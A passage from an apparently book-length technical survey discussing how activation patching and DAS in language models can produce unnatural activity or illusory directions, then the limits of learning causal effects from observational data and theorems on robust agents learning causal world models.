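Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this assumption fails. Suppose a network's activity on one class of inputs consists of two numbers and fills a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. A patch that takes the first number from one and the second from the other produces (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

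√(r² + r²) = r√2,

about 41 per cent further out than any natural activity. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates avoids this problem. With any other convex shape, some pair of natural points combines into a point outside it.

They then looked for such divergence in three common methods. Mean-difference patching takes the average difference in activity between two groups of inputs and adds it to the network's activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes activity as a mixture of a few features from a large dictionary and rebuilds it from that description. The researchers tested both methods on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. For the third method, DAS, they repeated an earlier experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters.

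Grant and colleagues measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance one set of points must move to match another. For all three methods, altered activity was further from natural activity than one natural sample was from another. Unlike the disc's divergence, the sparse autoencoder's arises even when nobody combines two runs, because its reconstructions are only approximate. Grant and colleagues stress that these measurements don't show that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

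### Divergence that later steps ignore

Some unusual activity has no effect on the rest of the calculation. Suppose the next step multiplies the activity h by a matrix W, and a patch adds a change v for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so everything after that step is the same, even if h + v is far from any activity that occurs naturally.

In one of the paper's synthetic cases, two variables rise and fall together, and later layers use only the sign of the second. Suppose one input gives (1, 1) and another gives (5, 5). Copying the second variable from the first input's run into the other run gives (5, 1), a combination that never occurs naturally. The sign is still positive, so the output doesn't change. The researcher can still correctly claim to have found the directions that carry the two variables.

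The same patch could mislead someone studying the layers in between. An early layer may respond to the size of the second variable before a later layer discards it, so the early layer's activity would differ from its activity in any natural run.

### Divergence that opens an unused pathway

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates pathways that are silent on natural inputs and so undermines a claim about how the network works. In their main example, a small network receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units:

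- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural cases. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the researchers add it to the class-B activity to turn B into A.

| Case | Activity | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
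|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the decision in both cases, but in case 1 the score is positive only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the scores would miss this and count both cases as successes.

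As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activity to the nearest mixture of the two natural class-A cases. The score falls to zero, and they conclude that divergence had caused the change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two class-A cases, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and no natural input produces that either.

A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value that makes C more likely. After the patch in case 1, the network outputs A if the context value is below 0.75 and C if it is above. Without the patch, the network outputs C only if the value exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch only at low context values would miss this effect. Grant and colleagues call it a dormant behavioural change, and they note that nobody can test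 every context.

Whether any of this is a problem depends on what the researcher claims. A researcher can correctly say that adding the average difference makes this network output A, at least at low context values, but would be wrong to say that the network normally recognises class A with unit 3. For this reason, Grant and colleagues argue that no fixed list of harmless divergences can serve every claim. Researchers may also want to create unnatural activity on purpose, for example to check that the network ignores a direction.

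### Training patches to stay close to natural activity

Grant and colleagues try to reduce divergence with the counterfactual latent loss, a penalty on patched activity ĥ that differs from a natural target h_CL:

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

The target is the average activity on real inputs that have the values the patch is supposed to produce. In the arithmetic example, the patched run should have s = 7 and c = 10, so the target could be the average activity over inputs such as (3, 4, 10) and (2, 5, 10). The researchers multiply this penalty by a weight ε and add it to the usual DAS objective.

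In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy. The original data contained few inputs with the right combinations of values, so the researchers had to generate a suitable input for each patch.

They also built a synthetic task with ten classes arranged on a grid of two variables, plus 16 inputs of pure noise. For this task, they replaced the DAS objective with the penalty, applied only along the directions that carry the two variables. The distance along those directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for ordinary DAS.

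In a harder test, they fitted the directions on a group of closely spaced classes and tested them on a widely spaced group, then did the reverse. The penalty again gave higher accuracy than ordinary DAS. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. But the runs used three objectives, and other differences between these objectives may explain part of this relation.

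An unused pathway can be active even when the distance is small, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty also doesn't distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence, and they tested the version aimed at particular directions only on simple synthetic tasks. The averages may also be poor training targets. In the three-unit network, the average class-A activity has a score of zero, so training patches to match it would produce activity that the network doesn't classify as A.

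### The dispute over illusory directions

Makelov and colleagues had described a related problem two years earlier. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its internal activity is three numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

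Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Copying the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Copying along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. This direction combines the disconnected number with the dormant one and leaves out the number that normally carries the signal. Because the disconnected number differs between the two runs, the patch moves the dormant one away from zero, which changes the output.

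Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands something to somebody, so the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that one block of the network contributed little to this task. The team used DAS to find a direction in that block that carried the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, whereas copying the block's entire activity increased it by 8 per cent. When the team removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction shrank to 13.5 per cent, which they took as a sign of an illusion.

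Wu and colleagues object that this last test also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third number carries the signal. But if a researcher removes the disconnected part of that direction too, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies the correct direction as an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard such effects as ordinary facts about the geometry of networks, which interpretability methods should be able to discover.

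Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels in the copying network depend on the choice of axes, since a suitable rotation turns the illusory direction into the faithful one. They argue that the GPT-2 result can't be dismissed this way, because the rotation would have to mix activity from separate components.

The two groups also disagree about the strength of the GPT-2 evidence. The patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to such a signal, so one that shifts half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues' best evidence is probably the comparison with copying the whole block, which transfers everything the other run computed there but did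 not move the answer in the intended direction.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) made this comparison at 18,221 places in six language models with up to 1 billion parameters. At 16,489 of those places, copying only the activity along a direction learned by DAS changed the output significantly more than copying all the activity.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a small example in which copying part of the activity has a larger effect than copying all of it. Suppose the source run would change the activity by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two numbers. Copying everything raises the output by 1. Copying along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by about 1.21, because this also increases the second number, which the source run would not change. Copying along the direction at right angles lowers the output by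 about 0.21. The two effects add up to 1, so the first exceeds the whole only because the second is negative. They also prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles always add up in this way.

Ordinary DAS training rewards a larger effect, so it tends to select such directions. In one movie review, copying all the activity at the word "cherished" in a middle layer produced 9 per cent of the effect of switching the whole input. Copying only the activity along a DAS direction at the same place produced 86 per cent. Most of the difference came from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on earlier ones. Fixing attention at its values in the unpatched run reduced the direction's effect to about 9 per cent. Training directions instead to match the effect of copying all the activity at the same place removed most of the excess across the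 models.

Makelov and colleagues recommend reporting the effect of every learned direction next to the effect of copying all the activity at the same place. This comparison would have exposed the mismatch in GPT-2, but it cannot settle every case. In the copying network, the illusory direction and the whole activity both give an output of 5. Another GPT-2 direction, which they validated as faithful, had an effect of 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for copying all the activity. An unusually large effect is therefore a reason to investigate a direction but does not prove that it is illusory.

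### Alignment maps that fit any hypothesis

DAS as described so far looks for straight directions, but a network might store information along curves or in more complicated ways. Researchers could allow for this with a flexible alignment map, a reversible function that translates activity into the hypothesis's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map may be any reversible function, it can, under reasonable assumptions, align any network with any algorithm for the task.

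Two of the assumptions explain why. One requires different inputs to produce different activity, so a flexible map can in principle recover the input. The other requires some activity to exist for every possible output, so the map can select activity that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the task with Mary and John. With flexible maps, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the task's algorithm with trained models too small to solve the task.

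Restricting maps to straight directions rules out these perfect fits, but it may also hide information that a network stores in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. They found that the maps needed for a perfect fit became simpler as training progressed, so the complexity of the map could be evidence about the network even when the accuracy is not. The restriction also leaves some problems unsolved, since Tanyel and Ayvaz found excess effects even with a single straight direction.

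### What a warning about unusual activity can establish

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents software that checks patched activity automatically. It analyses reward models, which score the answers of a language model during training. The software records a component's activity a on ordinary inputs, estimates its mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activity,

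D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

D is the distance from the average, adjusted for how much activity normally varies in each direction. By default, the software flags a patch if D is above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in score between the two answers, and pernicious otherwise.

A flag shows at most that the activity is unusual compared with the recorded sample, and with the formula as written, it may not show even that. The average of D² over natural activity equals the number of dimensions. These models' activity has 4,096 dimensions, so a typical natural value of D is about 64. A threshold of 2 would therefore flag almost everything, unless the software rescales the distance.

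A better threshold would still miss some problems. If a researcher copies a component's entire activity from another natural run, the copied activity is normal for that component but may never occur alongside the activity in the rest of the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz also point out that a DAS patch never changes activity by more than copying all of the activity would, so it can activate an unused pathway without an unusually large change.

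The labels are even less certain, because they depend on the size of the effect. A patch that correctly identifies an important mechanism should have a large effect, and a dormant change may have none in the context tested. Nadaf doesn't test whether the labels are right, and calls the tool "a partial mitigation, not a solution".

Grant and colleagues propose a more direct test. They find the natural activity most similar to the patched activity and use it to estimate which part of the patch is unnatural. They then add only that part to natural activity from many other inputs. If the output never changes noticeably, they classify the divergence as harmless. The test doesn't treat a large effect as suspicious in itself, but its result depends on which inputs the researcher tries. In the network with the third class, tests with context values below 0.75 would miss the switch to C.

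## Whether better models, causal inputs or more varied data remove the limit

Most of the repairs described so far added something the original records lacked. The climate researchers ran new simulations with random carbon dioxide levels, and reliable advice to job applicants required a causal model of what makes people good at the job. It would be easier if a larger network or better-chosen inputs made such additions unnecessary, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely when they can.

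### What observational records leave open

The main negative result is the causal hierarchy theorem. Pearl's hierarchy has three layers of questions: which things occur together, what would happen if someone acted, and what would have happened in a particular case had things been different. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that data from one layer almost never determine all the answers in the layer above. For almost any system, there is another that would produce the same observational records but respond differently to at least one intervention. Exceptions exist, but they have measure zero among all possible systems, meaning that a system drawn at random has zero probability of being one.

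They give the example of a drug that doctors usually prescribe to patients with high blood pressure. In this invented population, high blood pressure occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease, who are likely to survive. Of the patients who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet if everyone took it, only 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody did, 40 per cent would.

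Someone who knows how the doctors choose can calculate the 25 and 40 per cent from the records by adjusting for blood pressure, as the head teacher adjusted for preparation. But the same records could also come from a world where the drug causes high blood pressure and nothing hidden affects both treatment and survival. In that world, giving everyone the drug would raise survival from 32 to 74 per cent. No statistic computed from these records can distinguish the two worlds, but a doctor could do so by reporting that the high blood pressure came before the drug.

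Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power resolves the ambiguity, so a larger network trained on the same records still faces it. The theorem does not imply that large language models must get causal questions wrong, because their training text goes well beyond observational records and includes reports of trials and explanations of how things work. The theorem does not address whether that text contains enough information about a particular intervention.

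### Do causal questions need their own mathematics?

Some statisticians dispute that causal questions lie beyond ordinary probability. In his 2019 review, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, Andrew Gelman doubted that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue in *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* that a researcher can answer any causal question without special notation, by writing down one probability distribution that covers the world both as observed and after the intervention.

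Their example is aspirin. Let Z be the severity of a headache, T the dose a person takes and Y how long the headache lasts, with

T = Zᵃ × noise and Y = Zᵇ / Tᶜ × noise.

People with worse headaches take more aspirin. In one of their illustrations (a = 1.5, b = 2.68, c = 1), people who take twice the dose have headaches that last about 55 per cent longer, even though aspirin works. A model that predicts duration from dose alone would therefore make aspirin look harmful.

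The researchers add a second set of variables, Z\*, T\* and Y\*, for a world in which someone assigns the dose. They assume that severity has the same distribution in both worlds, that duration depends on severity and dose in the same way in both, and that the assigned dose is independent of severity. They can then use ordinary probability to show that the average duration is proportional to 1/T\*, so doubling the assigned dose halves the average duration of the headache.

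Pearl's method gives the same answer, because the three assumptions together amount to the definition of do(T = t). Mlodozeniec and colleagues write that "significant modelling assumptions are necessary to answer causal questions", and regard the disagreement as mostly semantic. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, also say that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. Both sides therefore accept that the survey of headaches is not enough, but they disagree about whether a researcher should state the missing assumptions with a do-operator or as part of a larger probability model.

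The difference over counterfactuals is more substantive. Suppose a friend took one tablet and her headache lasted all morning, and we want to know how she would have fared with a stronger one. Pearl's definition holds all background variation fixed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that some of this variation may come from small differences in how much drug each tablet contains, and there is little reason to assume that a different tablet would have had the same error. The same choice about what to hold fixed arises in the earlier question of whether a student keeps her luck in the exam if she skips the class, and neither notation determines which option is right.

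Under either notation, a network fitted only to doses and durations contains no link from the observed world to one in which doses are assigned, so someone has to supply that link.

### What the records can say without a causal model

A head teacher who refuses to make such assumptions can still learn something. Suppose nobody recorded how well prepared the students were. Half of them attended the revision class, 75 per cent of whom passed, and 25 per cent of the others passed. If everyone had to attend, the pass rate would be

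P(attends and passes) + P(stays away, but would pass with the class).

The first term is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The second is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.5, because half the students stayed away. The pass rate under compulsory attendance is therefore between 0.375 and 0.875. By the same reasoning, the pass rate without the class is between 0.125 and 0.625, so the effect of attending is between −0.25 and 0.75. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) credits Robins, Manski and Pearl with showing that observational data yield useful bounds of this kind.

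The calculation assumes that the class works as well when it is compulsory. If crowding made it less effective, the pass rate could still fall outside the range. With a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, bounds this cautious also never show whether the treatment helps, because the range for the effect always has a width of 1 and always includes zero, however many students there are.

Modest assumptions can narrow them considerably. The head teacher may be willing to assume that the class would not lower the pass rate of either group. It may also be reasonable to assume that the students who chose to attend would do at least as well as the others if both groups were treated alike. Both assumptions are true in the example.

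| Assumption | Pass rate if all attend | Pass rate if none attend | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about who attends or whether the class helps | 0.375 to 0.875 | 0.125 to 0.625 | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| The class harms neither group | 0.5 to 0.875 | 0.125 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Also, attenders would do at least as well as others | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Preparation recorded, no other common cause | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

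The predictor's 0.75 and its apparent effect of 0.50 are at the top of the ranges in the third row. They would be right only if the students who stayed away were just like those who came.

Bounds are most informative about policies that resemble present practice. The range for compulsory attendance is 0.5 wide because half the students stayed away. If 95 per cent had attended, it would be only 0.05 wide. None of the pneumonia patients in the database was treated at home, so the records alone are consistent with any risk of death at home from 0 to 100 per cent. Data from elsewhere can help. Park and Lee derive bounds for a new environment from experiments in other environments, and use these bounds to rule out poor actions before anyone tries them.

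### Predictors built to be stable

Another approach is to look for a relation that will still hold when conditions change. In *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) start with data from several environments, such as different hospitals or experiments. For every subset of the inputs, they test whether the outcome depends on that subset in the same way in all the environments. They keep only the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

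In the earlier example of blood-cell measurements in mice, disabling the gene changes how Y relates to its effect Z but not how Y relates to its cause A, so A passes the test and any subset containing Z fails. The method assumes that Y depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, but the environments must differ in other ways. If they are all alike, every subset passes, including the empty one, and the method returns no inputs.

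Dropping an input because part of its relation to the outcome is unstable also discards the stable part. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) proposes the surgery estimator, which can keep the input and remove only the unstable part. The developer draws a causal graph and marks the mechanisms that may change. The method removes those mechanisms from the probability model and predicts from what is left. The paper proves that this finds a stable relation in strictly more situations than methods that only choose which inputs to condition on.

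Suppose the revision class is offered at many schools that differ only in how students come to attend. The joint distribution is P(Z) P(X | Z) P(Y | X, Z), where Z is preparation, X is attendance and Y is passing. The developer marks P(X | Z) as unstable and removes it. If the original school recorded preparation but the new schools don't, this leaves the backdoor adjustment, which gives a probability of passing of 0.55 for a student who attends and 0.45 for one who doesn't.

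The next table compares the average squared errors of this stable predictor and the ordinary one, which outputs 0.75 and 0.25. Half the students in every school are well prepared.

| How often attendance matches preparation | Attenders who pass | Error of ordinary predictor | Error of stable predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (original school) | 75% | 0.188 | 0.228 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.213 | 0.233 |
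| 50% (coin toss) | 55% | 0.288 | 0.248 |
| 10% (mostly unprepared students attend) | 35% | 0.388 | 0.268 |

The stable predictor is more accurate when the link between preparation and attendance disappears or reverses, and its error varies much less from school to school. But when the link only weakens, the ordinary predictor remains more accurate, because attendance is still good evidence of preparation. The two predictors are equally accurate when attendance matches preparation 70 per cent of the time.

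### Tests on new domains

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether restricting predictors to causal inputs helps in practice. For each of 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they used existing knowledge to decide which inputs caused the outcome, trained predictors in one domain and tested them in another.

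Predictors that used all the inputs were more accurate than those that used only causes, in both the original domain and the new one. The causal predictors also lost at least as much accuracy between domains. Methods designed to learn causal relations from several domains did no better than standard predictors trained on the causal inputs. The researchers had to judge which inputs were causes, but their conclusion remained the same when they checked how much misclassifying inputs could affect the results.

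This is strong evidence against discarding inputs merely because they are not causes, at least for forecasts in a new place. It is consistent with the theory of invariant prediction, which protects against shifts of any size but usually makes predictions less accurate when the actual shift is small. The shifts in these tests came from natural differences between groups, places or periods, and presumably left many links between inputs and outcomes partly intact. In the table, they would resemble a move from 90 to 80 per cent.

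A deliberate intervention is more like the coin toss, because it cuts the link between an input and whatever normally determines it. Nastl and Hardt's tests include no cases where someone set an input from outside, so they do not show that a predictor with all the inputs can forecast the effect of doing so. The company in the hiring example could sensibly use GitHub activity to choose among applicants who have had no advice, but it would be wrong to expect that raising their activity would make them better programmers.

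Restricting a predictor to causal inputs is not enough to correct its answer to an interventional question. Attendance is a cause of passing, so a predictor that uses only attendance has only a causal input. It still outputs 0.75 for compulsory attendance, because an unrecorded common cause of attendance and passing distorts the relation between them. The inputs must account for the common causes. In the drug example, blood pressure does this, although it affects survival only by influencing who gets the drug.

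A newer test suggests that the training data may matter more than the causal structure built into a model. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares learned simulators of several interacting agents, some of which use a causal graph. On matched data, the graph had no direct effect, and with full observation a model without one had equally low errors outside the training distribution. The graph did help when the models could observe only part of the situation and when the layout of the environment changed. Interventions in the training data also helped the models handle larger numbers of agents. This is consistent with the climate emulator result, where adding an energy conservation law did not achieve the same improvement as training on runs with random carbon dioxide levels.

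### What an agent must know to cope with every shift

If training on enough varied data makes a predictor robust, the predictor must have learned something about causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim for decision-making agents in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent observes some facts about its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is the difference between the best possible average payoff and its own. If its regret is at most δ after every shift in a large enough set, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The errors in the model's probabilities are zero when δ is zero and grow in proportion to δ while it is small.

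The conditions are demanding:

- The shifts must include local interventions on every variable in the environment, such as fixing it at some value or adding a constant to it, as well as all random mixtures of these interventions.
- The best decision must depend on the distribution of the environment. Otherwise an agent could do well while knowing nothing about it.
- The decision must not affect the environment, only the payoff. This covers ordinary prediction but not most robots.
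- Whoever reads the causal model off the agent's decisions must know how the payoff works.

The theorem also excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable changes how much the payoff varies but never its average. The theorem allows the agent to know which shift has occurred. This knowledge makes the task easier, so the result also applies to agents that do equally well without it.

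The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether a randomly chosen student will pass, and wins one point if it is right. A researcher wants to learn the pass rate p under compulsory attendance but can see only the bets. When everyone attends, the agent bets on a pass. The researcher then mixes in another intervention: with probability q everyone attends and the exam is normal, and with probability 1 − q every student fails. The chance of a pass is now qp, so a perfect agent switches to betting on a fail when qp drops below one half. If the switch comes at q = 0.909, then

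p = 0.5 / 0.909 = 0.55.

The researcher repeats this with the class cancelled. The agent now starts by betting on a fail, so the researcher mixes in an intervention that makes every student pass, and calculates from the switching point that the pass rate is 0.45. The researcher has learned from the agent's bets that the class raises the pass rate by ten percentage points. In the full proof, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that affect the payoff directly and work back to their causes, holding the other variables fixed each time.

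If an imperfect agent may lose up to 0.05 points per bet on average, its switching points can be slightly off, and the researcher's estimate of the effect could be anywhere from about 5 to 16 percentage points. The researcher would miss an effect much smaller than this error. Richens and Everitt likewise find that weak causal relations may be missing from the model they recover.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because good decisions under every possible intervention contain far more information than observational records do. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't show that training will produce an agent that makes such decisions, and they say that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Together, the two theorems imply that an agent trained only on observational records cannot be robust to all these shifts, unless further assumptions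 supply the missing causal information.

### Later versions of the theorem

Several later results relax these conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as an industrial robot that moves and transforms the things around it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the range of shifts with a range of goals. Their agent acts in a single environment, which it observes fully and whose rules do not change, and can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show how to extract from its choices an estimate of the probability P that an action in one state leads to another. The error is at most

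√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event with a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps. An agent that succeeds only half as often as it could must handle goals of up to 101 steps to guarantee the same precision. An agent that is perfect at achieving immediate results but has no competence beyond them need not have learned a world model, because nothing useful about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices. The guarantee is also less useful for rare events, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than the event's probability.

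*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of test goals, and it allows the agent's choices to be partly random. If the agent observes its environment fully and choosing an action amounts to intervening, its behaviour is enough to work out approximately how its actions affect the next state. It is not enough in general to work out counterfactuals, even if the agent is perfect. Nayebi also proves that agents that see only part of their environment must keep track of whatever differences in their past matter for the predictions being tested, but no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

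### Why passing a few tests is not enough

These theorems assume good performance across a very large set of shifts or goals. Success in a handful of new environments does not establish that premise, so it does not show that a model has learned the underlying causes.

Suppose a developer fits a predictor at the school where attendance always matched preparation, then tests it at three others where 30, 50 and 80 per cent of students are well prepared. The distributions differ widely, but at each school the well-prepared students attend and the others do not. The predictor passes all three tests no matter how much of the 0.6 gap in pass rates it attributes to attendance and how much to preparation. Data from a hundred more such schools would not show which split is right, because attendance and preparation would still always match.

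Bellot and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how each treatment affects blood pressure and the chance of success in the patients it was trained on. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at one value. The researchers construct two internal models that the agent could have, which agree on every result seen in training. Under the first model, treatment 1 would succeed in 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20 per cent. Under the second, treatment 1 would succeed in 40 per cent and treatment 0 in 80 per cent. The two models lead to opposite choices, and observers could not tell which one the agent uses by watching it treat its original patients.

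The researchers also derive bounds on what such an agent could believe, similar to those for the revision class. In this example, the difference in success between treatments 1 and 0 could be anything from −40 to 80 percentage points, so neither choice can be ruled out. The bounds tend to be tighter when the new intervention sets a variable to a value that was already common in training. The researchers assume that the agent's model is correct for the original patients and that the agent chooses the best action according to that model. A less competent agent could be even harder to predict.

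Varied tests are therefore useful to the extent that they include the change someone plans to make. Testing a predictor at one school that assigned places by coin toss gives better evidence of whether it will stay accurate under compulsory attendance than testing it at a hundred schools where the prepared students were always the ones who attended.
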